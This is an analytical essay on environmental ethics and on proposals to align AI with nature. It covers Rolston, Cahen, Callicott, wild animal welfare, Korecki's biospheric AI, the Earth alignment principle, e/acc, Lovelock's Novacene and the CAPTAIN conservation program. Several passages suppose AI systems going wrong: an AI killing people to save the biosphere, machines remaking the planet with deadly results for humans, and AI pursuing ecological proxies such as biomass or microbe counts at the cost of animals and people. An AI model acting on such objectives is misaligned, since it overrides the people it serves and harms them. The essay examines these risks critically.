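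Rolston's view doesn't require anyone to preserve a particular arrangement of species. A forest can burn and grow back differently while the process that generates new species continues. Rolston's view also gives a reason to prefer today's biosphere to one with only microbial mats, since today's contains animals that value their lives.

It is hard to argue from the value of nature's products to the value of the process that makes them. Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, describes the standard criticism that being useful for producing valuable things can't make something valuable in itself. A medicine factory, for example, is worth protecting because of the medicine, so losing it would matter much less if another factory could make the same medicine. The process that generates species has also produced parasites and driven most species extinct,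 so anyone who credits it with the good results should count the bad ones too.

Rolston takes seriously an objection to valuing ecosystems as wholes. The objection is that an organism's parts work together, but "from the skin out, everything is different". Black walnut trees release chemicals that poison other plants. Chokecherries feed blackbirds, but the fruit is bait that gets the birds to spread the seeds. If an ecosystem is only the result of such struggles, it may not have a good of its own to respect.

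### Can an ecosystem be owed anything?

The philosopher Harley Cahen developed this objection into an argument in 1988. Many environmental ethicists think people can have duties to a plant, even though it feels nothing, because it persistently pursues its own biological goals. Cahen argued that this reasoning doesn't extend to ecosystems, because a thing's goals can give it interests but the by-products of its parts' behaviour can't. The forest in Michigan appears to be trying to restore its shade only because each sapling grows towards the light. An ecosystem could have goals of its own only if selection had acted on whole communities, but mainstream biology explained communities by selection among individuals. Cahen concluded that ecosystems have no interests and that nobody owes them moral concern.

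The argument depends on biology, so new evidence could change its conclusion. It might already fail for lichens, whose partners have become a single unit of selection. It still holds for most forests and lakes, because the evidence that selection shapes whole communities in the wild is weak. For the biosphere, the answer depends on whether persistence selection can give a goal to something that never had competitors. If it can, then by Cahen's reasoning the biosphere could have an interest in persisting. That interest would give people a reason to prevent the end of all life, but not to save whales, because the biosphere would persist without them.

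Callicott's theory doesn't make value depend on goals, so it offers a way around Cahen's argument. Callicott thinks people can value land for its own sake, as parents value their children, and not only for what it does for them. This is plausible even for things without goals. Many people would think it wrong to burn a great painting even if nobody would ever see it again. But it doesn't follow that the painting has been wronged, and Cahen's question was whether people owe anything to the ecosystem itself. If an ecosystem's value comes from the people who love it, that value also depends on who they are and what they love about it.

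Others reply that Cahen has the wrong idea of a function. The philosophers Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard have proposed that a part's function in an ecosystem is whatever it does to make the ecosystem more likely to persist. On a steep slope, for example, tree roots keep soil from washing away. Cahen would call this a by-product of how trees feed themselves, but on the newer account it is a function, whatever its evolutionary history.

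This gives ecologists a usable standard, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same ecosystem persisting. If the wood on the slope turns into heath, one ecologist could say it has perished and another could say it has adapted. Having functions also doesn't show that a thing can be better or worse off. Oil helps an engine last, but few people think it benefits the engine. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, discusses a related challenge from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who criticizes theories on which a thing's welfare doesn't depend on its own point of view. If Sumner is right, plants and ecosystems have no welfare to protect.

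Another reply is that explaining a goal mechanically shouldn't make it disappear. *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* points out that if such explanations did remove goals, and humans turned out to be mechanisms, they would have no goals or interests either. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a plant's goals because chemistry explains them. It doesn't answer Cahen, who accepted that plants have goals and objected only to treating side effects as goals.

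### Sacrificing members for the whole

If the good of the community is the ultimate measure, its members seem expendable. *Inherit the Wasteland* explains that if people should cull a species that threatens the whole, consistency requires culling humans too, because they threaten it more than deer do. The American animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called this view "environmental fascism" in 1983.

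Callicott's critics had good reason to worry. In 1980 he wrote that the worth of individuals, including humans, depends on their relation to the whole community. He also suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears.

Callicott later answered that the land ethic adds to older duties without replacing them. Someone who recognizes duties to the land still has to respect human rights, just as someone who becomes a citizen of a country still has duties to their family. When duties conflict, Callicott puts those to older and closer communities ahead of those to newer and more distant ones, but stronger interests can reverse that order. Parents should feed their own children before other people's, for instance, but shouldn't buy them luxuries while children nearby go hungry.

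Callicott tests these rules on a dispute over logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, home of the spotted owl. The loggers have the closer claim because they are fellow humans. But ending the logging would take away only their jobs and way of life, which Callicott thinks they could replace, while continuing it would destroy the forest and drive the owl extinct. He therefore sides with the forest, though he would not if saving it meant killing the loggers.

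So Callicott's mature view doesn't call for culling people. But he has no method for measuring how strong a forest's interest is, and he says he uses the word "interests" only "for lack of a better word". If Cahen is right that ecosystems have no interests, then only the interests of the owls, trees and other organisms in the forest can be weighed on its behalf under the rule. Putting loggers' lives first also relies on ordinary human ethics, which the land ethic borrows rather than derives from nature.

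This answer protects wild animals less than it protects humans. Callicott's older duties are mainly duties to humans, so adding the land ethic to them still allows people to shoot deer for the good of the woods. Regan's charge remains serious for anyone who thinks deer also have rights.

### A million eggs

Anyone who cares about individual animals also has to ask whether ordinary life in the wild is good for those animals. Suppose a fish lays a million eggs over her lifetime. In a stable population, on average two of her young survive to adulthood, one to replace her and one to replace a male, and the other 999,998 die before reaching it.

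Ng thought that most animals that die before breeding have more suffering than enjoyment in their lives, since they typically starve or get eaten. Because so many species produce far more young than survive, he concluded that suffering probably predominates in nature. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, made a similar case using the million or so cod that he estimated lived in the Gulf of Maine. He assumed that each lays two million eggs at a time, that a tenth of these become young fish, that there is a one-in-ten chance that young fish feel anything, and that each suffers for ten seconds as it dies. By his calculation, every spawning then produces over 6,300 years of suffering. (He counted every cod as laying eggs, so the figure halves if half of them are male.)

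That total leaves out any enjoyment the surviving fish have. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, include it, assuming that each survivor lives for 16 years. On Horta's other assumptions, a million eggs produce 100,000 young fish, and discounting for the doubt about whether they feel anything leaves 10,000. At 10 seconds of suffering each, the total is 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. The two survivors live for a combined 11,680 days. If their enjoyment is on average a thousandth as intense as the dying fish's suffering, it is equivalent to 11.7 days at the intensity of that suffering, about ten times the total suffering.

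Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. The table gives both totals in days at the intensity of the dying fish's suffering.

| Assumptions | Suffering of the young | Enjoyment of the two survivors |
|---|---|---|
| One million eggs in a lifetime | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| Two million eggs in a lifetime | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Two million eggs in each of ten spawnings | 23.1 | 11.7 |
| Ten such spawnings, with adult enjoyment ten times as intense | 23.1 | 116.8 |

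Browning and Veit use the figures in the second row. They say that pleasure outweighs suffering by more than eight to one, but their numbers give about five to one. They also count only one spawning in the cod's lifetime, and with ten the suffering would be about twice the enjoyment. Nobody can measure a cod's average mood to within a thousandth of its worst pain, so we can't use this arithmetic to determine whether pleasure or suffering predominates. It does show that counting deaths isn't enough, because one long life can contain more experience than thousands of very short ones.

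### A mathematical argument and its correction

Ng also had an argument that didn't depend on guessing how animals feel. He assumed that enjoyment evolved to reward behaviour that leads to breeding, and suffering to punish behaviour that prevents it. Both use energy and other resources, and each extra unit produces less additional feeling. Ng concluded that evolution should then produce more suffering than enjoyment overall.

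More than two decades later he and the economist Zach Groff found a mistake in the mathematics. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, assume that selection maximizes the contrast between the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds and the suffering of one that fails. If *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, the resources spent must satisfy

E + nS = M(n + 1)

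where *E* is the amount spent on the successful animal's enjoyment, *S* is the amount spent on each failure's suffering, and *M* is the average available per animal. Suffering is a worse bargain when failure is common, because the species has to pay for it *n* times. Selection should therefore make each failure suffer less as failures become more common. Whether the total goes up or down depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Ng's original conclusion holds if they diminish so fast that even the square of the feeling levels off, and simple diminishing returns don't guarantee that.

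Groff and Ng illustrate this with a logarithmic curve. In a simple version, spending *C* units produces a feeling of strength ln(1 + *C*). Suppose nine animals fail for each one that succeeds. If *M* is 1, the best split gives the successful animal an enjoyment of 2.30 and each of the others a suffering of 0.11, or 0.95 in total, so enjoyment is greater. If *M* is 3, the successful animal's enjoyment rises only to 3.00, while the others' suffering rises to 0.80 each, or 7.19 in total, so suffering is greater. Groff and Ng tentatively suggest that the balance may shift towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

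The corrected model leaves it uncertain whether nature contains more enjoyment than suffering, and it doesn't directly challenge the argument from early deaths. Groff stressed both points in a talk also called *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* In response to the talk, Michelle Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, questioned whether animals that fail to breed always have bad lives. Most ants, for example, never breed because their queens do it for them. She also noted that evolution rarely finds the true optimum for any single trait.

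### What wild lives may be like

Browning and Veit offer several reasons to think that wild lives may be better than they look. Predators often kill quickly, since prey left alive might escape. Rats that have been near a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect, so fear may dull the pain of an attack. Many unpleasant feelings have pleasant counterparts. Hunger makes an animal look for food, for example, and eating feels good. Animals play, explore and mate, and simply being alive may feel mildly good to them. Very young animals may have duller feelings than adults, if they feel anything at all.

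Most of this evidence is indirect. The researchers didn't test whether rats feel less pain while a cat is killing them, and an animal that starves never gets the reward of eating. Browning and Veit accept that they haven't shown most wild lives are good. They mainly conclude that scientists need to measure welfare in the wild, species by species and at different life stages, because intuitions can support either side.

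Whether wild animals have good lives could change what people should do with a forest. If most of its animals have lives worse than not living at all, clearing it might reduce suffering, an idea Browning and Veit report as the "logic of the logger". If most of them have good lives, clearing it would destroy a great deal of happiness. A follower of Leopold would oppose the clearing in both cases.

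## What proposals to align AI with nature ask for

Most people who want AI to serve nature choose a standard themselves, such as a limit on warming or extinctions, and ask developers to respect it. A few want civilization or its machines to follow a direction they believe nature already has, or expect machines to follow it unprompted. Biologists haven't settled whether nature has a goal, and evidence about what ecosystems optimize matters much more to this second group.

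### A duty not to harm the biosphere

Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, complains that researchers try to align AI with human values although people don't share the same values. He looks for a minimal rule with wide appeal, and derives it from two premises:

- AI should not harm humans.
- Harming the biosphere harms humans.

Korecki argues that AI should not harm the biosphere because AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms humans. He assumes the first premise. To support the second, he compares humans to the cells of an organ or the organs of a body, and points out that people depend on the cycles that renew oxygen, water and crops. He acknowledges that this reasoning puts humans first, and adds that for people who think the biosphere has moral rights, harming it would be wrong whatever the effect on humans.

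The proposal then depends on what counts as harm. Korecki starts by counting damage to any part of the biosphere, but narrows this because organisms constantly kill each other to live. He says that death is part of the biosphere's cycles, and that real harm is breaking those cycles or destroying living systems faster than they can regenerate. He also gives two more general definitions. One counts any large loss of the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming" as harm, and a simpler one counts a fall in the number of living beings that the biosphere can support.

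These definitions can conflict. Fertilizer that turns a clear lake green usually increases the number of living things in it, because algae are tiny and numerous, so the lake is unharmed by the simpler definition. It may be harmed by the other definition, because it loses its plants and fish, leaving fewer kinds of organism to evolve. But nobody knows how to measure possibilities of becoming. For example, the microbes that filled the air with oxygen ended some possibilities for life and created others, including animals.

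The second premise also fails for small harms. If a beetle goes extinct on a remote island, the biosphere loses some future possibilities, but probably no human is worse off. If Korecki counts only damage that harms people, his conclusion protects only the parts of nature that people need. His rule also doesn't cover cases where protecting the biosphere would hurt someone. For example, clearing a forest for farmland destroys habitat but may feed families who have no other source of food.

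Korecki considers the fear that an AI might kill people to save the biosphere. He replies that people are part of the biosphere, so a rule against harming it could protect them too. But by his own account, deaths harm the biosphere only if they break its cycles or reduce the life it can support. Comparing people to organs doesn't help, since surgeons remove a diseased organ to save the body. Only his first premise, an ordinary human rule, clearly protects people.

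Korecki also suggests making an AI physically dependent on the biosphere. Engineers would give it a body that works only while particular biological cycles continue, and that decomposes at the end of its life. He thinks such an AI would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere and would want to protect it. But it would have no reason to protect cycles it didn't use. If its body ran on fuel from rotting plants, a plantation of fast-growing grass might suit it better than an old forest. Humans already depend completely on the biosphere and still damage it.

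Korecki wants AI to avoid harming nature, not to manage it. He considers harm easier to recognize than flourishing, and calls using AI to optimize the biosphere "misguided with our current minimal understanding". Helping one species survive can hurt another and upset an equilibrium. He would rather use AI to learn about nature, for example by decoding the calls of sperm whales, while disturbing it as little as possible. He mentions that people often interpret the biosphere as striving for equilibrium, but his warning doesn't depend on that being true, because intervening in a system we don't understand can do damage whether or not the system has a goal.

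### Limits for the planet

Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, write mainly for governments, companies and investors. They want people to develop and use AI to promote "planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind", and they set three criteria:

- AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
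- People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not become concentrated.
- AI should support social trust and reliable information, which societies need to make long-term decisions.

Planetary boundaries are limits that a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, the loss of biodiversity and the use of fresh water. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the air now contains more than 420. Gaffney and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment that found people had crossed six of the nine boundaries.

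Rockström's group chose the boundaries to keep the Earth in conditions like those of the Holocene, the period of about 11,700 years since the last ice age, when people developed farming and cities. The Earth has also been stable in other states, including near-total ice cover that lasted millions of years, but the words "for the benefit of humankind" exclude such states. An AI that kept the planet in Holocene conditions indefinitely would have to override the climate's natural course by preventing the next ice age.

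Gaffney and colleagues worry more about AI's effects on the whole economy than about the electricity it uses. They describe the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient process makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and total consumption rises. They therefore want governments to consider classifying an AI application as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if it could foreseeably threaten the Earth system's stability.

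"Planetary stewardship" can cover many policies, so a numerical target makes it more specific. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's announcement, *ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney's new article calls for "Earth Alignment"*, links the principle to halving emissions every decade, which would leave an eighth of them after 30 years. People chose that target and could have chosen a faster or slower one.

Rogers (2026), in *An Ecological Constitution for Artificial Intelligence*, would make the planetary boundaries mandatory constraints on what AI systems do. He developed the constitution over a year with the chatbots Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. He writes that no existing alignment framework mentions planetary boundaries, although Gaffney and colleagues had published one that uses them the year before. Their proposal starts from human benefit, while Rogers starts from ecocentrism. Because scientists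 set the boundaries around conditions that suit people, Rogers needs a further argument that those conditions are also best for the biosphere.

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng propose adding "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback", which would draw on planetary boundaries, computer models of the Earth, environmental sensors, databases of products' environmental impacts, and ecological knowledge that Indigenous peoples consent to share. An AI asked to plan a factory's production for maximum profit would also report what each option would do to the climate, water and wildlife, and leave the choice to people.

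The Earth doesn't supply this feedback the way human raters do. A sensor can measure a river's temperature at 24 °C, but someone has to decide whether that is too warm. Morris and Peng accept that nobody can combine carbon, extinctions and fresh water into one training signal without making value judgements. A commenter on their proposal asked whether the Earth wants to stay the same or change. Morris and Peng don't need an answer, because their targets come from what people want the Earth to be like.

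### Side effects and imitation

An AI can do exactly what its developers intended and still damage the environment. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, illustrates this with self-driving cars. In one study she cites, smoother driving cuts a car's operating emissions by an average of 21%. But easier travel encourages people to travel more, by an estimated 2% to 47%. If the 21% saving applies to every mile, operating emissions would fall by about 19% at the low end of that range and rise by about 16% at the high end, breaking even when people drive about 27% further. When manufacturing and infrastructure are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than other electric cars.

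Pérez-Ortiz's approach, which she calls planet-centred AI, would require developers to map such effects before building a system. They would also compare the system with simpler alternatives, including no AI at all, and plan in advance how to withdraw it. The system's goals would come from national and international agendas such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments negotiated. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to show the trade-offs instead of combining everything into one score, because people disagree about objectives in areas like conservation.

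Pérez-Ortiz argues that treating the environment only as a source of future harm to humans can delay a response to environmental damage. This is a reply to people who think human-centred AI already covers these concerns because such damage eventually hurts people. The argument is a good reason to monitor soil and fish directly, but it doesn't depend on soil or fish having goals.

She also predicts that where feedbacks are strong and objectives are disputed, AI optimized for narrow goals is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She calls this prediction falsifiable. Researchers could test it by comparing systems built in the two ways, but they would first have to agree on what counts as instability.

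Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok (2025), in *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, object that even "sustainable" AI usually treats nature as something for people to repair and control. One of their examples of AI intervening in nature is an underwater robot that finds crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kills them by injection. They want engineers to learn from the biosphere instead. They start with principles from Janine Benyus, who writes about designs inspired by nature. Her principles include "Nature runs on sunlight" and "Nature recycles everything".

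Stellinga and colleagues admit that biologists don't all accept these principles, and there are large exceptions. Coal is plant matter that has gone unrecycled for hundreds of millions of years, and some microbes deep underground live on hydrogen from rocks instead of sunlight. An engineer can still copy natural recycling because it saves materials. It is riskier to copy something on the grounds that natural forms are what they call "sustainable by nature", because natural systems can also destroy themselves, as the soil bacteria that died in their own acid did.

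In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask for AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing". They list health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, all of which are human concerns. They want users and communities to define flourishing for themselves. A marsh can't do this, so people would have to define it for the marsh.

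### Following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, present the movement's reasoning as physics. They write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations".

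Their argument starts with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself when energy flows through it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They see evolution, intelligence and capitalism as forms of this process, and so argue that people should let markets experiment with new technology instead of regulating it heavily.

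The e/acc proposal would favour machines over forests if the machines captured energy better, so it isn't a plan to protect living nature. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

The theorem they cite says something narrower than they need. It compares a process with the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

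Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and *k* is a physical constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to reverse, which is why a smashed egg never reassembles itself. To compare two futures, we must also know how easily matter can reach each one. A dry log would produce far more entropy by burning than by lying in a shed, but it can lie there for decades if nobody lights it. A general principle of maximum entropy production would support Jezos and bayeslord's case, but physicists still dispute it and it fails in simple models of food webs.

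Jezos and bayeslord also claim that the universe favours turning energy into entropy, but then say e/acc aims to turn it into "utility", which is a different quantity. A forest fire and a hospital both turn useful energy into waste heat, and nothing in thermodynamics favours the hospital, so the preference for intelligence and growth is Jezos and bayeslord's own.

They also argue that a society should protect variety and competition, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. But the theorem leaves out the changes organisms cause in their surroundings, such as the harm cheating plankton do as they spread. Competition between companies can do similar harm if each profits by polluting a river they all use.

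Even a real tendency in nature wouldn't show what people should do. In a comment below the notes, one reader tells a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can return to the soil. Few patients would accept that reason, even if the doctor were right about the chemistry.

### Machines that keep the Earth cool

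In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that intelligent machines would protect the biosphere out of self-interest. He called them cyborgs, though he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials and descended from today's AI. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from the book, he wrote that they would need the organic world to keep the planet cool, "initially at least". He therefore expected Gaia to "keep the peace" between people and machines. If he was right, developers wouldn't need to give AI an ecological objective.

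Lovelock's reason is that machines are also vulnerable to heat. The Earth's average temperature is about 15 °C. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he argues that at about 47 °C the planet would enter an irreversible phase. Warm oceans would fill the air with water vapour, which traps heat and evaporates more water, until the Earth resembled Venus. He wrote that beyond that point "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment".

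Machines on Earth would have a much weaker interest in the climate than living things have, though they would have good reason to avoid being stuck on a planet as hot as Venus. According to Lovelock, people can barely live at 47 °C. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) reports that the most heat-tolerant known land plant, a grass aided by a fungus, survives up to about 65 °C. A few microbes live at up to about 120 °C. Manufacturers commonly rate ordinary computer chips for surroundings of up to 70 °C and military ones for up to 125 °C, and NASA engineers have run silicon carbide circuits for weeks at 460 °C, the temperature of Venus's surface.

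Machines might therefore tolerate warming that was disastrous for people, as long as it stopped short of the runaway stage. Lovelock suggested that the danger might begin at an average of 30 °C, 15 degrees above today's. An interest in staying cool also sets no lower limit on temperature, because computers shed heat more easily in cold surroundings. An Earth covered in ice could suit a data centre even though most life on the surface would be dead.

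The materials that machines need differ even more from those that organisms need. Organisms need liquid water, carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and animals also need oxygen. Stellinga and colleagues list silicon, lithium, copper and steel among the materials behind AI, along with electricity and water for cooling. Machines can get electricity from sunlight without plants, and oxygen and moisture corrode many metals. Mining can also damage living things directly. Stellinga and colleagues describe lithium extraction that uses huge amounts of water and irreversibly harms the local ecosystem.

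Lovelock's best reply is that machines would still need life to control the climate. He told BBC Science Focus, in *James Lovelock*, that plants must remain because something has to capture sunlight and turn it into energy and food. But in the same interview he suggested cyborgs could cool the Earth with mirrors, which wouldn't require plants. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, points out that it isn't clear why cyborgs would need humans for climate control either.

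Lovelock accepted much of this. According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, he thought cyborgs might replace plants with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air, or might wonder why they should stay on Earth. Powell writes in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* that in the later stage of the forecast, machines remake the planet to suit themselves, quite possibly with deadly results for people.

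Lovelock also told Powell that cyborgs might not worry about the brightening sun, because they would think at least 10,000 times faster than people and the danger would seem unbelievably distant. At that speed, a century would feel like a million years. This weakens his argument, since the sun's heat was one of his main reasons for expecting them to cooperate.

Korecki proposes giving AI a biological body so that it would depend on nature, as Lovelock expected machines to do anyway. That dependence would have to be maintained constantly, because a capable machine that relied on a forest could find another source of power.

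### What criticism of Gaia affects

The proposals can be sorted by where their targets come from:

| Proposal | Target | Basis for the target | Does it need nature to have a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korecki | No harm to the biosphere | Mainly a duty not to harm humans | No |
| Gaffney and colleagues | A stable planet, fair access and social trust | Benefit to humankind | No |
| Rogers | Planetary boundaries as fixed limits | Ecocentric ethics | No |
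| Morris and Peng | Ecological measures used in training | Human preferences and planetary stability | No |
| Pérez-Ortiz | Shared global goals | National and international agendas | No |
| Stellinga and colleagues | AI that learns from living systems | Respect for the biosphere | Only if nature's methods are good because they are natural |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Human and ecological flourishing | Choices by users and communities | No |
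| Jezos and bayeslord | Growing civilizations that capture more energy | A supposed thermodynamic tendency | Yes |
| Lovelock | A cool planet | Machines' supposed need for Gaia | Yes |

Rogers also sets a human standard, even though he rejects putting humans first. People can value a forest for its own sake without believing that it has a goal.

If Gaia's critics are right, the Earth has stayed habitable largely through luck and the chemistry of rocks. Gaffney and colleagues would have a stronger case for caution, because people couldn't count on life to correct their mistakes. Korecki's comparison of humanity to an organ would fail, but people would still need food, water and oxygen. Lovelock's forecast would lose its basis, because machines that need a cool planet would have no reason to keep living things that don't cool it.

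Proposals based on human standards would gain little even if Gaia's critics were wrong. A biosphere that stabilizes the climate over a million years still won't remove this century's carbon dioxide in time to help anyone now alive. The e/acc argument doesn't mention Gaia, so evidence about the Earth's climate barely affects it. But it also assumes that people can learn what they should want from what a system tends to do.

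### Choosing the baseline, the timescale and the trade-offs

Korecki presents a duty to the biosphere partly as a way around disagreements over human values. But people who accept that duty can still disagree about what the biosphere should be like. The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialization, and the planetary boundary is 350. Scientists can estimate the effects of either level, but a resident of a low-lying island and an oil worker may want different levels.

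They also have to choose how far ahead the AI should look. Foresters sometimes burn undergrowth deliberately, which kills small animals and releases carbon at once but can prevent a much larger fire years later. An AI judged on each year's results would have little reason to light the fire, while one judged over 30 years might light it regularly, and facts about the forest don't determine which period is correct.

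The trade-offs are hardest to avoid. Suppose an AI is comparing three plans for a river valley. A dam would save 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year but eliminate four local species. Wind turbines would save 60,000 tonnes and eliminate one species. Leaving the valley alone would save no carbon dioxide and eliminate no species. None of these plans is better than another on both counts, so the AI needs to know how many tonnes a year one species is worth. The dam is best if a species is worth less than about 13,300 tonnes, the turbines are best if it is worth between that and 60,000, and leaving the valley alone is best if it is worth more.

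Pérez-Ortiz would have the AI show people all three plans and let them argue over which to choose. That is sensible for a decision about one valley, but an AI that makes thousands of smaller decisions a day can't consult people about each one. Someone has to give it an exchange rate or let it learn one from past decisions, which also reflect people's values.

Ecological targets can still narrow a disagreement. Morris and Peng describe the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a clear success. Scientists could measure the damage and trace it to particular chemicals, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. But by 2020, governments had not fully achieved any of the 20 targets set under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those targets were vague, and no single measure captures biodiversity. Governments with different values can agree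 on a limit when the harm is obvious and measurable, but harm to much of what people value in nature is less obvious or harder to measure.

When nature has legal representation, people still have to decide what is in its interest. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and authorized two representatives to speak for it. That year an Indian court also declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons, but it appointed as their guardians serving officials from the administration that had failed to control the rivers' pollution. India's Supreme Court suspended the order four months later.

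Korecki suggests that language models could represent animals and ecosystems, partly because human representatives may have interests of their own. But a model's output on a river's behalf depends on the texts and instructions its developers choose. On the island with goats and a rare plant, a model representing the island might recommend shooting the goats if it was trained on Leopold's land ethic, or sparing them if animal rights advocates trained it.

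## What happens when an ecological measure becomes an AI's objective

Developers can give an AI an ecological goal without first showing that nature has a goal. They could pick a measurable property of an ecosystem, such as the mass of its living things or its number of species, and tell the AI to increase it. Any such number is only a proxy, and different proxies lead to different decisions.

Suppose an AI is choosing between three plans for a 100-hectare farm on drained peat, which now holds about 100,000 tonnes of carbon. The table gives invented but plausible results after 50 years.

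| Plan | Living biomass (tonnes) | Species | Carbon in plants and soil (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer plantation | 15,000 | 150 | 95,000 |
| Flower meadow | 800 | 500 | 70,000 |
| Restored bog | 1,500 | 250 | 101,000 |

An AI maximizing biomass would plant the conifers, one maximizing the number of species would sow the meadow, and one maximizing carbon would block the drains and let the bog return. They would choose different plans even if they agreed on every number in the table, so better surveys wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The best plan by one measure can be the worst by another. The plantation has the fewest species, and the meadow loses 30,000 tonnes of carbon because drained peat decays.

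Training can add a further error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a trained model doesn't perfectly pursue even the objective its developers specify, because training relies on limited data and approximations. For example, an AI rewarded for the number of species on simulated farms might learn to dig ponds because ponds raised the count in the simulation. It might then dig ponds on real farms where they don't increase the number of species.

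### A warmer planet full of microbes

The same problem arises for the whole Earth. Tyrrell argues, according to Boyle, that a slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably have higher net primary productivity, which is the new tissue that plants and other photosynthesizing organisms make, minus what they use in respiration. Tyrrell uses this as evidence against the Gaia hypothesis, because it suggests that nothing keeps the climate at the best level for growth. If he is right, an AI told to maximize plant growth would have a reason to warm the planet until growth peaked, even if this harmed coral reefs or coastal cities.

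If Tyrrell is wrong and a cooler Earth would be more productive, the AI would have a reason to cool it instead. Either way, the AI would treat today's climate as something to change. Developers could forbid it to alter the temperature, but it could still raise productivity by fertilizing lakes until they turned green. The developers would have to keep adding prohibitions, each based on their own view of what matters.

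Korecki's simpler definition of harm, a fall in the number of living beings the biosphere can support, leads to an even stranger result when used as an AI's objective. The Earth has roughly 10³⁰ microbes and well under a trillion birds and mammals, so an AI maximizing the total could eliminate every bird and mammal if this increased the number of microbes by one part in a billion billion. Maximizing biomass instead would favor trees, since plants make up about 80% of it and animals less than 1%.

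Korecki wants a biospheric AI to respect several objectives at once, and doesn't propose maximizing this number. But the number is also a poor test of harm. If every whale died, the total would hardly change, and might even rise as bacteria fed on the carcasses.

### Choosing nature reserves

Ecological measures have worked better in narrower tasks. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN, a program that chooses which areas of land or sea to protect. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many strategies and shifts towards those that earn more reward. CAPTAIN learns in simulated landscapes where thousands of species can grow, spread and die while human disturbance increases and the climate changes.

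At each step, the program surveys the landscape and can protect one block of it, if enough of a fixed budget remains. Protection keeps logging and other disturbance low inside the block but doesn't stop climate change. The reward is the total value of the surviving species. If every species has the same value, the program learns to minimize extinctions.

In 250 simulations, CAPTAIN with a full survey of every species' numbers at each step protected 26% more species on average than a strategy that chose blocks at random. It did almost as well, at 24.9%, with the kind of error-prone species lists that volunteers collect. With a single error-free survey at the start, the improvement was only 20%, so repeating the survey mattered more than making it accurate.

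The program also learned to choose blocks with different species, which worked better than simply choosing the blocks with the most. Two species-rich blocks may contain mostly the same species. In one simulation, its reserves included 447 species but only 421 survived, because the changing climate killed some of the protected species.

When Silvestro and colleagues changed the reward to value species by their commercial worth, such as the price of timber, the program reduced species losses by only 10.9% compared with random choice. When they rewarded it for the total area protected, it bought the cheapest land. Compared with random choice, it protected 27.6% more area, but species losses were 13.6% higher. Governments can make the same mistake without AI, since international agreements often set targets for protected area.

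Marxan, the standard planning program at the time, normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a set target, such as protecting 10% of each species' range. The team gave both programs the same budget. CAPTAIN lost fewer species than Marxan in 64% of simulations when both chose all their reserves at once, and in 77% when they added one reserve at a time.

Another test compared CAPTAIN and Marxan on a map of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. Each program could protect at most 10% of the island and had to cover at least 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN managed this in 68% of its attempts and Marxan in no more than 2%. The difference is large, but the test compared only maps of proposed areas and did not measure which trees would survive if those areas were protected.

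### Carbon against species

By November 2026, the team had extended CAPTAIN to restoring damaged land. In Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, the program earns a combined reward

R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × savings

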